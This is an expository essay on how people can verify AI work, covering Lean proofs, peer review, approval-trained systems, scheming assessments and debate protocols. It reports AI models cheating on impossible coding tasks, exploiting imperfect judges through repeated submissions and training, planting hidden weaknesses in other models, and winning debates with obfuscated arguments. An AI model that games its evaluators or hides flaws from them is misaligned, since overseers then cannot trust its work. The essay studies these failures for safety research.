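This statement is false, even though it looks right and Lean accepts the definition. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. The real theorem requires $a$, $b$ and $c$ to be greater than zero, but the kernel cannot detect that the writer left this out. If someone asked an AI system to prove or disprove "FermatsLastTheorem", the system could give a one-line disproof, and the kernel would be right to accept it. A person who heard only that Lean had checked the disproof would think that a famous theorem had been disproved.

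If such a mistake makes a true statement false, a system trying to prove it will get stuck, which is a warning. *AI4SLT* (2026), which reports on a project to formalise part of the theory of machine learning, describes three false statements that the AI system trying to prove them failed to catch in several rounds of checking. The system kept leaving the proofs unfinished and proposing larger and larger rewrites until a person found counterexamples. There is no such warning if the mistake makes a statement too easy to prove. *Sage* (2026) gives the example of a question about whether a number with some property exists, written as "such a number exists or it does not". A system can prove that in one step without determining whether the number exists.

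For many theorems, a mathematician who knows Lean can check the statement in minutes. Fermat's Last Theorem can be checked this way without reading the 13 million lines of its proof. Other statements require much more reading. In 2026, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of a certain kind of algebraic structure. To know what that proof establishes, a person would have to understand about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author has met nobody who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list, and considers the proof's success by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This is good evidence, though indirect, because a badly defined group would probably have left a gap in the list and made the theorem false. The argument works only for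 statements that a mistake would probably make false.

### How much checking 722 manuscripts received

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released mathematical results in 722 AI-written manuscripts. If each manuscript had two referees, as some of the First Proof submissions did, thirty referees would have to write about 48 reports each, so people would check the manuscripts more slowly than AI can write them.

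OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error (a plus where there should have been a minus, or the reverse). According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error broke the argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Sign errors are common and easy for a reader to miss, but a proof checker catches them because a step with the wrong sign does not follow from the step before. None of the three manuscripts came with Lean code. The withdrawals do not give an error rate, because nobody could have read all the other manuscripts within a day.

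Around 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the code did not always cover the main result. Xena counts 290 theorems with code and finds that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. For example, one manuscript announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its code is a corollary from partway through the paper, which is impressive in itself but does not establish the conjecture.

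Before relying on one of these results, a person should at least compare the formal statement with the one in the paper and then run the check. By mid-November people had not done this systematically, though Xena's author saw no reason to expect the results to fail. This is far less work than refereeing the proof, but it requires someone who knows both Lean and the field.

### Knowing that a proof is right without understanding it

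A person can confirm that the Jacobian counterexample works without understanding why. The calculation shows that hundreds of terms cancel, but doesn't explain the cancellation. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen tried to explain it. They could explain which combinations of variables appear in the formulas, but not their coefficients.

The mathematician Peter Scholze spent much of 2019 obsessed with the proof of one theorem. He understood the argument as well as anyone could but still had what Lean (2026) quotes as "small lingering" doubts about it. In 2020 he challenged users of proof checkers to formalise the proof, and in 2022 they finished, confirming that the theorem was correct.

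Scholze and Tao are also among the 25 Fields Medal winners who signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The signatories accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they object to AI companies treating those problems as a benchmark, because solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a person who solved a famous problem almost always found a new idea along the way. Other mathematicians then spent years simplifying the idea until students could learn it from a textbook. The signatories fear that a rapid flow of true-or-false answers, often announced without a proper write-up, will leave no time for that work.

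Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but expects the medallists' objections to become less convincing over time. In one of the *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he points out that standards of proof and understanding have changed before. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups already ran to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician could fully absorb. People can work together to interpret what an AI system produces, as they did with that proof.

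Both sides agree that people can verify the results, but they disagree about whether understanding will follow. The Jacobian case offers some support to each side. Tao's explanation, published within days, starts from the fact that multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three different linear factors, any of which could have been the original linear polynomial, so three different pairs of polynomials give the same cubic. A small change to a pair cannot swap the factors, so the map is still invertible near each pair. Tao then restricts this multiplication to a set that turns out to be equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, which yields the counterexample. The calculation proves that the last step works, but Tao has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

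Tao was writing about a single example that fits on three lines. Most of the 722 manuscripts will not get a reader as skilled as Tao, and a formal proof may not help the readers they do get. The mathematician David Bessis objects, Physics World reports, that people cannot always understand proofs written for Lean, so the insight that usually comes with a new proof may be lost.

How much this matters depends on what a person needs from the theorem. An engineer who only needs it to be true loses nothing. Whether the Jacobian conjecture also fails with two variables is still an open question, and a mathematician trying to answer it needs to know why the three-variable example works. Knowing that the determinant is $-2$ gives little help with that.

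## Tasks whose results cannot be checked directly

Mathematicians can have a program check a proof because they can state exactly what the proof must show. People usually ask AI systems for work such as plans, designs, advice and research conclusions, which comes with neither an exact statement of what would make it correct nor a proof that a program could check. No program can confirm that an operation is the right choice for a patient. A reader of a biology paper can look for clumsy fraud or suspicious statistics, but the paper alone does not contain enough information to settle whether its conclusion is true.

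AI safety researchers disagree about how much it matters that some results cannot be checked directly. Some think judging such work is still far easier than producing it, so people can delegate a great deal to systems that outperform them. Others expect people to approve seriously flawed work because they do not know which flaws to look for. Much of the dispute is about alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, because one leading plan is to have AI systems do most of that research.

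### Why judging may still be easier

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike, who then worked at OpenAI, notes that companies spend far less effort evaluating employees than the employees spend on their jobs. He argues that the evaluations still carry some information, because otherwise promotions and firings would be random, and companies that skipped evaluations would outcompete the rest.

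Leike's most detailed example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Writing a paper for it takes perhaps 1,000 hours, while four reviews of three hours each take 12. When two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time. That is only somewhat higher than the 62.5% expected if each committee had accepted a random quarter of the papers. Agreement above chance doesn't show that the decisions were correct, but it does show that the reviewers were responding to something real in the papers, with about 1% of the effort that went into writing them.

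In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, makes the broader claim that verification is much easier than generation in virtually every field. He argues that practical experience in research and development shows this. For example, an engineer who could not have invented a new battery can charge it and measure how long it lasts.

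Leike adds that if people could not tell good alignment research from bad, even a human researcher who solved alignment would be unable to convince the others. That outcome would be bad, but this is not evidence that people can tell the difference.

Leike also names exceptions. Buyers of nutritional supplements cannot test what is in them without a laboratory, so many products on the market do not work. In the talk quoted earlier, Leike doubted that anyone has a good way to tell which economic policies are good. The exceptions that matter most for AI involve deception. A malicious AI system could plant a hidden weakness in another model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who did not know this was possible would miss it. If a reviewer is afraid to run suspicious code, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw. The battery engineer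 can test safely and does not have to worry about deception.

### What the buyer of a refrigerator can check

In *My AI model delta compared to Christiano* (2024), Wentworth thinks that people already fail at judging ordinary purchases. He predicts that close research into almost any object in the house would reveal a flaw that the owner had not noticed and would have paid to avoid. For example, a badly placed screen makes people tilt their heads without noticing, and their necks get sore hours later. Companies have little reason to fix such flaws because buyers who don't know what to look for don't reward them for it.

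Someone buying a refrigerator can check its price, size and noise, and whether it keeps milk cold. But the buyer wants the refrigerator that is best by their own long-term values, and Wentworth cannot write down a test for that. What people say they want and what they choose both differ from what they value in the long run. A formal proof that one refrigerator is best would not help, because the buyer could not tell whether the proof's assumptions about their values were right. The faulty statement of Fermat's Last Theorem had a similar problem, but a mathematician could find that mistake.

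One reply is that choosing a refrigerator is not a problem in the P and NP sense, because those classes contain only exactly stated questions. If the buyer had a quick formula that gave every refrigerator the right score, a computer could score every model in the shop and pick the best. The buyer lacks that formula, and more computing power would not supply it. This reply is correct, but the buyer still has no way to test the choice. It also means that neither side can settle the dispute by appealing to P versus NP, as Leike partly does.

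Another reply is that judging only has to be easier than producing, not easy in itself. People can tell that a chair is comfortable without being able to make one, and a chair with a flaw they missed is usually still better than any they could build. This answers the objection for household goods, since people clearly gain by buying things they cannot fully assess.

Wentworth answers that one property is enough to cause a disaster if it is both hard to check and necessary for survival. The two sides are then answering different questions, since whether delegation saves effort depends on how hard judging is compared with producing, while its safety depends on how likely the judge is to miss a fatal flaw. A judge can be far better at judging than at producing and still miss too many fatal flaws.

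Refrigerators once had a flaw that buyers could not detect by using them. From the 1930s, many used chlorofluorocarbons as coolants, partly because these gases do not burn and are not very poisonous. Buyers could confirm that their food stayed cold, but neither they nor the manufacturers knew to consider the effect on the ozone layer. Chemists worked out only in 1974 that the gases could destroy it.

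Even after seeing the result, people cannot always identify a flaw. Wentworth imagines a company whose product works only if all 100 workers do their parts correctly. The product fails, and the worker who made one connector cannot tell whether that connector caused the failure. Finding out would be a large and expensive project.

### Arguments that convince people too easily

Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for work on cryptography, worries more that people will accept bad proposals than that they will reject good ones. In an exchange with Christiano, Dai argued that people readily believe informal arguments with hidden flaws, as the history of philosophy shows. Making an argument formal helps only partly, because people still need an informal argument that the formal terms match what they care about. People who learn to distrust their first impressions and keep looking for objections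 must still decide when they have looked long enough to act.

Christiano replied that people make mistakes but still find it easier to recognise a good encryption system than to invent one, and easier to recognise an attack than to discover it. Dai pointed to AES, a widely used encryption standard. He guessed that designing AES took perhaps a tenth of the effort researchers had already spent learning what attacks were possible. Even with that knowledge, nobody could prove AES secure. If someone learned how to recognise a secure system, designing one would be trivial compared with the work that came before.

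Christiano counts the effort of judging a system once people know what to look for, while Dai also counts the effort of learning what to look for. Both can be right about cryptography. Dai's approach seems more relevant to AI safety, because researchers do not yet have a settled list of the ways an alignment proposal can fail. Dai also considers cryptography easier than AI safety.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), goes further in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues that people cannot work out whether a very capable AI system's plan will have good results, because the plan takes effect through a world that the system understands better than they do. He compares this to sending the design of an air conditioner back to the thirteenth century. People then could study a correct design and still not see why cold air would come out, because the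 design relies on physical laws they did not know. He concludes that if people can fully understand the effects of a system's plan in advance, the system is much weaker than they are in that field.

The mathematical results in the previous section show that this conclusion is too strong as a general rule. People who had not found the Jacobian counterexample could still check every relevant fact about it. But the counterexample has no side effects to check for. The thirteenth-century villagers could build the air conditioner and feel that it worked, as Christiano would expect, but they could not foresee what the coolant would do to the atmosphere. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore most convincing for plans that people cannot first try on a small scale, or whose harm would take years to appear.

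### Confirming that a program does nothing else

Even a request with an easy test can leave the judge unsure. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Yudkowsky gives the example of someone asking an AI system for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can run the program on a thousand scrambled cubes and count the moves. But the program might solve every cube while also using the computer's memory in a pattern that sends out mobile phone signals.

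Yudkowsky calls this the "X and only X" problem. The test confirms X, that the program solves cubes. The user also wants to know that it does not do some other thing, Y, and nobody has a complete list of the Ys. Training has the same weakness, because developers can easily score a system on doing X but have no simple way to score it on avoiding every possible Y. Yudkowsky guesses that difficulties like this could add two years to a careful developer's work, compared with a careless developer who trains only for X.

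An AI system that imitated a trustworthy person exactly would avoid the problem, since its work would have only the properties of that person's work. Christiano agrees but thinks exact imitation is implausible. Yudkowsky points out that an imitation merely good enough to fool people would not help, because its work could have any additional property that people cannot detect.

Christiano proposes two steps. First, in what he calls informed oversight, a more capable AI system oversees the one doing the work and can inspect its internal workings. In the cube example, the overseer might detect that the system it oversees chose certain memory operations because of the signals they produce, which no test on cubes would reveal. Second, researchers search for situations in which the system would behave especially badly, or try to show that it would not, either by proof or by understanding its internal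 workings.

This answer has the judge examine how the program came about instead of the finished program, so it addresses Yudkowsky's point that testing for X gives no information about Y. But it requires an overseer that is trustworthy and more capable than the first system. Christiano hopes to build such overseers in stages, each one helped by those before it. He considers both steps hard problems but is not very pessimistic about either. Until someone solves them, the user of the cube program can only limit the harm, for instance by keeping the computer in a room that blocks radio signals, and that works only for a Y the user has thought of.

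### How many wrong answers an imperfect judge approves

A judge who is usually right can still approve mostly wrong answers. Suppose a judge approves 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If a fraction $p$ of all answers is correct, then the fraction of approved answers that is correct is

$$\frac{0.95\,p}{0.95\,p + 0.10\,(1-p)}$$

For 1,000 answers this gives the following results:

| Correct answers among 1,000 | Correct and approved | Wrong but approved | Share of approved answers that are correct |
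|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 50 | 90% |
| 100 | 95 | 90 | 51% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 99 | 9% |

The judge is equally good in every row, but its approval is less reliable in the lower rows because there are more wrong answers to approve by mistake. Correct answers are usually rarer on harder tasks, so the judge's approval is least reliable on the tasks where people most want help.

Approving a larger share of correct answers barely helps a judge. If only 1% of answers are correct, a judge who approved all of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones would be right about only 9% of approved answers. A stricter judge who approved just 10% of correct answers and one wrong answer in 10,000 would be right about 91%. The stricter judge would reject nine in ten correct answers, but an AI system can easily produce more. In the discussion with Dai and Christiano, Leike argued that rejecting good proposals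 matters much less than accepting bad ones.

More judges can help if they make different mistakes. Suppose that 1% of answers are correct and an answer has to pass two judges, each as accurate as the one in the table. If their mistakes are independent, the share of approved answers that are correct rises from 9% with one judge to 48% with two, and requiring a third judge's approval raises it to 90%. If all three judges miss the same errors, the share stays close to 9%.

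The initial share of correct answers depends on how the answers were produced. Wentworth expects that, of all possible ten-page documents a reviewer would consider a good alignment proposal, only a tiny fraction would actually be good, because being good is an extra, complicated requirement. Christiano objected that the same argument would also count against proposals by human researchers, who also write documents that look good. Wentworth answered that human authors can observe their own reasoning and have reasons to trust it that do not appear on the page. Christiano's objection shows that counting documents is not enough, since nobody picks a proposal at random from those that look good. But a system that searches for whatever a reviewer will approve comes closer to doing so than a researcher trying to find the truth.

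### Why selecting for approval leaves the errors that judges miss

A system can exploit an imperfect judge by trying repeatedly. If it submits 20 wrong answers to the judge in the table, and the judge's mistakes are independent, there is an 88% chance that the judge approves at least one. If the user keeps the first approved answer and discards the rest, they may never find out how many answers the judge rejected before it.

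Training on approval has a more lasting effect. Suppose that of the 1,000 answers, 100 are correct, 810 have an obvious flaw that the judge always catches, and 90 have a subtle flaw that the judge never catches. The judge approves 95 of the correct answers and all 90 with subtle flaws. If training then teaches the system to produce answers like the approved ones, in the same proportions, the judge approves about 97% of the answers in the next round, up from 18.5%. Only about half of the approved answers are correct, as before, although the higher approval rate makes the system look enormously better. The judge now approves every wrong answer, because the system no longer produces the kind that this judge could catch.

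Each further round slightly lowers the share of approved answers that are correct, because the judge rejects 5% of correct answers but none with a subtle flaw. After 20 rounds, only about 28% of approved answers would be correct. In real training, the proportions may not change so regularly, and a system that learns to avoid obvious mistakes may also become better at the task.

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that human mistakes are regular enough to predict, so a system that learns to predict human approval as accurately as possible has to learn the mistakes too.

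### Why AI research may be harder to judge than human research

Everyone in this dispute accepts that people judge some things well, and Bowkis and colleagues try to say where judgement fails. They call a task fuzzy if it has no clear criterion of success. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people reliably recognise a bus in a picture, though nobody can define exactly what makes a picture show one. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise if human judgement on it is systematically mistaken.

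They think alignment research contains many such tasks, because researchers cannot safely measure what they most want to know, which is how a possibly dangerous system would act if it could do serious harm. Instead, researchers test its honesty in artificial situations, examine its internal workings or experiment on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply about the real case. Someone must then combine all this into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next AI system is not scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own).

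Human researchers make errors in this work too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why reviewers may find the errors of AI systems harder to spot:

1. Training on approval concentrates errors among those that reviewers miss.
2. AI systems make mistakes unlike human ones. Language models can recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, for example, so a test can reveal that it is a test in ways no human reviewer would think to check.
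3. Copies of one system share the same training and internal settings, so they tend to make the same mistakes.
4. AI systems produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and connections between the results become harder to trace.
5. The research may eventually depend on arguments that no person can follow.

These are predictions, and Bowkis and colleagues say that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. They cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7, a model from April 2026, tried to cheat 45% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Researchers could measure this because they knew the tasks were impossible. A reviewer can also search all of a system's work for a shared mistake, but only after someone has found it once.

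### Ten papers that share one assumption

A safety assessment can be badly wrong even if none of the research behind it contains a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI system writing ten papers, each with some evidence that the system's successor is not scheming. Together the papers make a strong case if they are independent, but if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, the case is only as strong as that theory.

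An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 50% chance that the new system is scheming, and each paper's result is three times as likely if the system is not scheming as if it is. If the reviewer treats the ten papers as independent, they multiply the odds against scheming by $3^{10}$, or 59,049, so the chance of scheming falls to about 1 in 59,000. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the papers' shared theory is false, in which case they provide no evidence either way and the chance of scheming remains 50%. That possibility alone contributes 5 percentage points, so the overall chance of scheming is about 1 in 20, some 3,000 times the first estimate.

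A reviewer who knows about the shared theory can allow for it. Other connections are hard to see, and a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them appear related. Connections can also appear suddenly. If the new system learned to influence its own training, every paper that assumed it could not would fail at the same time. Safety engineers in other fields draw networks that show which pieces of evidence depend on which. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that these could help, but people can draw only the connections they know about. An AI system could pick a few decisive papers to make the evidence simpler to combine, but the reviewer would then have to trust its choice.

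According to Bowkis and colleagues, the usual proposals for AI-assisted oversight do not solve this because they divide a question into parts and assume that the answers are easy to combine, when combining them is the hard part here.

### Whether later correction comes in time

The best reply to this is that science has progressed even though scientists often judge badly. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous ether, a substance supposed to carry light waves, although there was no good evidence for it. An 1887 experiment by Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect it, and in 1905 Einstein's theory of special relativity made it unnecessary. Physicists did not need to judge the idea correctly at first, because later work exposed the mistake.

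Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) that much alignment research resembles biology, physics or computer science, where people have a decent record of evaluating results. He considers people worse at evaluating philosophy and predictions about the distant future. On this view, AI companies can test many alignment ideas by experiment instead of relying on whether an argument sounds convincing.

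Bowkis and colleagues accept that science corrects itself, but say it does this better in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, than in psychology, where they are not. In alignment research, they argue, the correction may come too late. The mistaken belief in the ether lasted for decades without hurting anyone, but if alignment researchers wrongly conclude that a system is safe, a company may deploy it before anyone finds the error, and they could learn of it only when the system causes a catastrophe.

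Christiano agrees with part of this in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He thinks companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so commercial failure will not force them to solve it in time. But he argues that people can still learn before the first critical attempt, even if they must succeed on it. Researchers can reproduce small versions of the failures they fear in systems too weak to do much damage, and see which remedies work.

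The disagreement is therefore largely about how much researchers can learn about strong systems from weak ones. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers can reliably test their methods only on systems that are weaker than people and often state bad intentions openly. The methods may stop working on more capable systems. Experiments on weak systems can correct many errors, but they cannot by themselves show that the next system will resemble the ones tested. Someone still has to judge whether it will, and Bowkis and colleagues distrust that kind of judgement.

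### When checking is possible but expensive

Sometimes people could check the work but don't have the time or resources to do it. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) describes this problem in scientific publishing. Writing a plausible paper used to take enough time and expertise to keep out a good deal of bad work. AI has removed most of that effort without making papers much easier to check. Ma cites a report in *Nature* that AI had written 21% of the reviews for one major AI conference, so some reviews may now take less effort without checking the papers properly.

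Ma thinks that a paper's validity, meaning whether the evidence supports the claims, often takes the most work to check. A reviewer can form a first impression of novelty and importance from the abstract and a figure. To check validity, the reviewer has to find each claim, locate the evidence for it, and work out the author's unstated assumptions. Every careful reader has to repeat this work, so if it takes four hours, 50 readers spend 200 hours on it.

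Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" with each paper, a diagram that links every claim to its evidence and assumptions. If drawing one took the author 20 hours and cut the work of each of 50 readers to one hour, the total would fall from 200 hours to 70. Readers could test one link at a time and would more easily notice missing evidence. The diagram would not prove the paper right, however, and a careless author could have AI produce a plausible diagram too.

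Ma doubts that better AI would solve the problem, even if it could check papers as easily as it writes them. Companies that sell fake papers can keep using unreliable systems as long as journals and employers reward plausible work. A better generator also lets one person produce many more papers, and someone still has to run the checker on each one.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put the cost of checking into an economic model. They write the cost of verifying a task as

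$$c_H = w(S)\,\frac{t}{S}$$

Here $t$ is the time before the true result becomes known, $S$ is the checker's experience, and $w(S)$ is the value of the checker's time. A programmer learns within moments whether code runs, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a company was worth funding. In the model, the wait is a cost because the checker remains responsible for any undiscovered error. Experience helps checkers foresee the result sooner, but experienced checkers' time costs more. If one checker has twice the experience of another and their time costs three times as much, verification costs 50% more.

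Meanwhile, the cost of having AI do the task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. Catalini and colleagues define a "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that AI can do more cheaply than people, minus the share that people can afford to verify. This gap can be zero even when nobody can afford to verify anything the AI does. That would happen if AI could do half of all tasks more cheaply than people, and people could afford to verify only the other half. The model therefore also includes a measure of the tasks that AI can do more cheaply than people and that people can afford to verify.

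For the remaining tasks that AI does cheaply, Catalini and colleagues expect many companies to use the work unchecked, because the companies benefit immediately and other people bear much of the risk. They also expect there to be fewer good checkers. People learn to recognise bad work partly by doing routine work early in their careers, and companies are giving that work to AI. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI, the obvious way to save money, can create false confidence when the two systems have the same blind spots.

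## How criticism and debate could help a weaker judge

A judge who would not have found a flaw alone can often confirm one that someone else points out. For example, a patient who did not know to ask about a drug interaction can look it up once a critic names the two drugs. AI systems can also act as critics, and researchers hope this will help people judge work far beyond their own ability.

### What a critic's silence leaves open

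Like the software flaws discussed earlier, any flaw that a critic names is a certificate that the work is bad. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) gives a reason to expect language models to find mistakes in their own answers, namely that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it.

When the critic names no flaw, the judge learns much less. The work may be sound, but the critic may also have missed a flaw or withheld it. Suppose that 50 of 100 answers are flawed and that the critic never raises a false alarm. A critic that finds 80% of the flawed answers names no flaw in 60 answers, of which 10 (17%) are flawed. A critic that finds only 20% names no flaw in 90 answers, of which 40 (44%) are flawed. The judge cannot tell from the critic's silence how good the critic is. Researchers can test a critic by planting flaws, but this only measures how well it finds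 the kinds of flaw that people know how to plant.

People are also more likely to find nothing to criticise as AI systems improve. In the 2022 study, this happened with under 15% of the answers from the worst models and over 30% of those from the best. Better models presumably make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may also be harder to notice, and the study's figures do not show how much each of these contributes.

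A critic can also object to something that is not a flaw, so someone has to criticise the objections too. The two drugs might be dangerous together only at much higher doses, and a patient who heard only the objection would then reject a good plan.

### How a debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed letting this exchange continue until the judge can decide. Two AI systems see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "choose whoever said the most useful true thing". One debater's gain is the other's loss. Developers would train the debaters by having them play against each other many times, as they do with programs that play Go. After training, the systems could answer questions without debating each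 time.

Irving and colleagues give the example of someone asking where to go on holiday. One debater suggests Alaska, and the other suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second points out that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure after any of these statements, so feeling sure is a bad reason to stop the debate. It should end when one side has no further argument that it expects would change the judge's mind.

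If a debater gives up on Alaska and suggests Hawaii instead, that debater loses, because Bali was already a good enough reply to Alaska. This rule keeps the debate to one line of argument. The judge hears about the beaches in Bali or the summers in Alaska only if a debater needs to mention them to win.

The proposal depends on the claim that, in a debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the best way to win. Irving and colleagues say experiments are needed to tell whether the claim holds in any particular setting. Debate gives the critic a reason to point out a decisive flaw it knows of, since it is likely to lose otherwise, but this doesn't help when the critic is unable to find the flaw.

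### Finding one wrong step in a million

A debate can settle a claim that rests on far more steps than the judge could check. Suppose an AI system claims that an account which opened empty holds £5 million after 1,048,576 transactions. At ten seconds each, a person would need about 121 days without sleep to check them all. Because 1,048,576 is $2^{20}$, the list can be split in half repeatedly, forming a binary tree that reaches single transactions after 20 levels of branching.

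The opponent says that the final balance is wrong, so the system must state the balance halfway through. If the halfway balance is wrong, there is a mistake in the first half. If it is right, there is a mistake in the second half, which starts from a correct balance and ends with a wrong one. The opponent picks the half that it disputes, and the system states the balance in the middle of that half. The number of disputed transactions falls to 524,288, then to 262,144, and after 20 rounds to one. The judge then does a single sum to check that transaction against the claimed balances before and after it.

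If the final balance is right, the system can state the true balance every time, and the last sum will be correct whichever halves the opponent picks. If the final balance is wrong, an opponent who knows the true balances can always pick a half whose stated starting balance is right and whose stated ending balance is wrong, so the last sum will be incorrect. The judge can therefore settle the dispute by checking one sum, without looking at the other 1,048,575 transactions. Doubling the number of transactions adds only one round.

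Even with perfect debaters, a judge cannot settle every question with the same fixed amount of reading. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that if the answer depends on all $n$ pieces of the input, the number of bits the judge must inspect grows at least in proportion to $\log n$.

### Why perfect debaters could settle questions in PSPACE

A judge limited to P can check a certificate quickly, which is enough for questions in NP. Irving and colleagues show that the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE by watching a debate between perfect players. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer using an amount of memory below some fixed power of the question's length, however long it takes. It includes everything in P and NP.

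Halving shows why this is possible. A computer with 300 bits of memory can be in at most $2^{300}$ states, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. If it returned to an earlier state it would repeat itself forever, so any calculation that finishes does so within that many steps. Two debaters can argue about the contents of the memory halfway through, as they argued about the balance. After 300 rounds of halving, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

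In symbols, let $H$ be the judge's fast procedure and $q$ the question. If one system supplies a certificate $x_1$, as in NP, the question is whether some $x_1$ makes $H(q, x_1)$ accept. If an opponent may reply with $x_2$, the question becomes whether some $x_1$ survives every possible reply. A longer debate continues the pattern:

$$\exists x_1\, \forall x_2\, \exists x_3\, \forall x_4 \cdots\ H(q, x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4, \ldots)$$

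Here $\exists$ means "there is" and $\forall$ means "for every". Every question in PSPACE can take this form. The full reason for the answer is a vast tree of possible statements and replies, but the judge needs to see only one path through it. Similarly, a novice who watches two perfect players finish a game of Go can count the score to tell who had the winning position.

The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and never miss a winning reply, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and do not expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE. Still, the result shows that people may be able to use a much stronger system's answers even when the judge is weak.

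### What the judge must still be able to do

Real judges have prior beliefs, so the honest debater may lose if both debaters rely on a true premise that the judge rejects. The PSPACE result suggests that above some level of judging ability, the debaters' ability becomes the main limit, but Irving and colleagues do not know whether people reach that level.

Debates are harder to judge when they involve concepts the judge does not know. If the debaters agree that one mathematical object is the "left adjoint" of another and that left adjoints are unique, a judge who has never heard of left adjoints can still see that the object must be unique. But people often use concepts in ways they cannot reduce to such rules. A debater in the 1830s could not have shown by logic alone that germs exist.

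The two debaters must also be about equally strong, or one may tell lies that the other cannot refute. Using copies of the same AI system solves this problem, but the copies are likely to miss the same errors.

Experiments with AI judges give some support to the idea of a threshold. In the 2018 paper, a program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when two debaters chose them. The debaters could not lie about a pixel, a safeguard that most debates would lack. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system advises the judge. Debate did better only when the weak AI judge was above a certain level of ability.

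### Errors that neither debater can find

In the bank account example, the opponent knew every balance. Debate can fail when the opponent lacks such knowledge. Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions and reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater could often construct a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could find the error. They call this an obfuscated argument.

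Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim, $F$. The debater can pick a statement $A$ that, as far as either side can tell, is equally likely to be true or false, and then assert both "$A$" and "if $A$, then $F$". If $A$ is false, the first assertion is wrong and the second is true, because logicians count an "if" statement as true when its first part is false. If $A$ is true, only the second assertion is wrong, because $F$ is false. So exactly one assertion is wrong, and neither debater knows which.

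The dishonest debater can split each assertion again. After 20 rounds there are 1,048,576 possible assertions, and only one is false. The opponent has to guess at every split, so the chance of leading the judge to the false one is about one in a million. In nearly every debate the judge checks a true assertion, so the dishonest debater wins.

For example, a quick test proves that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, is not prime, but does not reveal its factors. A dishonest debater could claim that the number is prime, divide the possible smaller factors into two ranges, and say that neither range contains a factor. The opponent knows that this is false but would have to factor the number to say which range contains one. Barnes and Christiano do not think this argument would fool a judge for long, because the honest side could explain why proving the test correct is much easier than finding the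 factors. They could not find such a clear difference in the physics debates.

A judge could refuse to accept any long argument that a single error would ruin, but this would also exclude some honest arguments. Whether such an argument is honest or dishonest, one debater says that every step is very probably right, and the other says that there is an error somewhere but cannot locate it. Every step the judge checks in an honest argument is right, and so is almost every step in a dishonest one.

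This greatly reduces what debate can guarantee. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to P, the judge can rely only on answers to problems in a class called MA, which resembles NP except that the checker may toss coins and has a small chance of being wrong. In effect, the debaters would have to be able to write out the whole argument, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that even when an AI system's own calculation is short, a version that people can judge may be too long for the system to produce.

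### Letting the opponent doubt without finding the error

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) designed a debate in which the opponent does not have to find the error. One AI system, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks a claim whose estimate it challenges as too high or too low, and splits that claim in turn. At the end, the judge decides one small claim directly. The prover's reward depends on how large an error it exposes in the estimates and whether it got the direction right.

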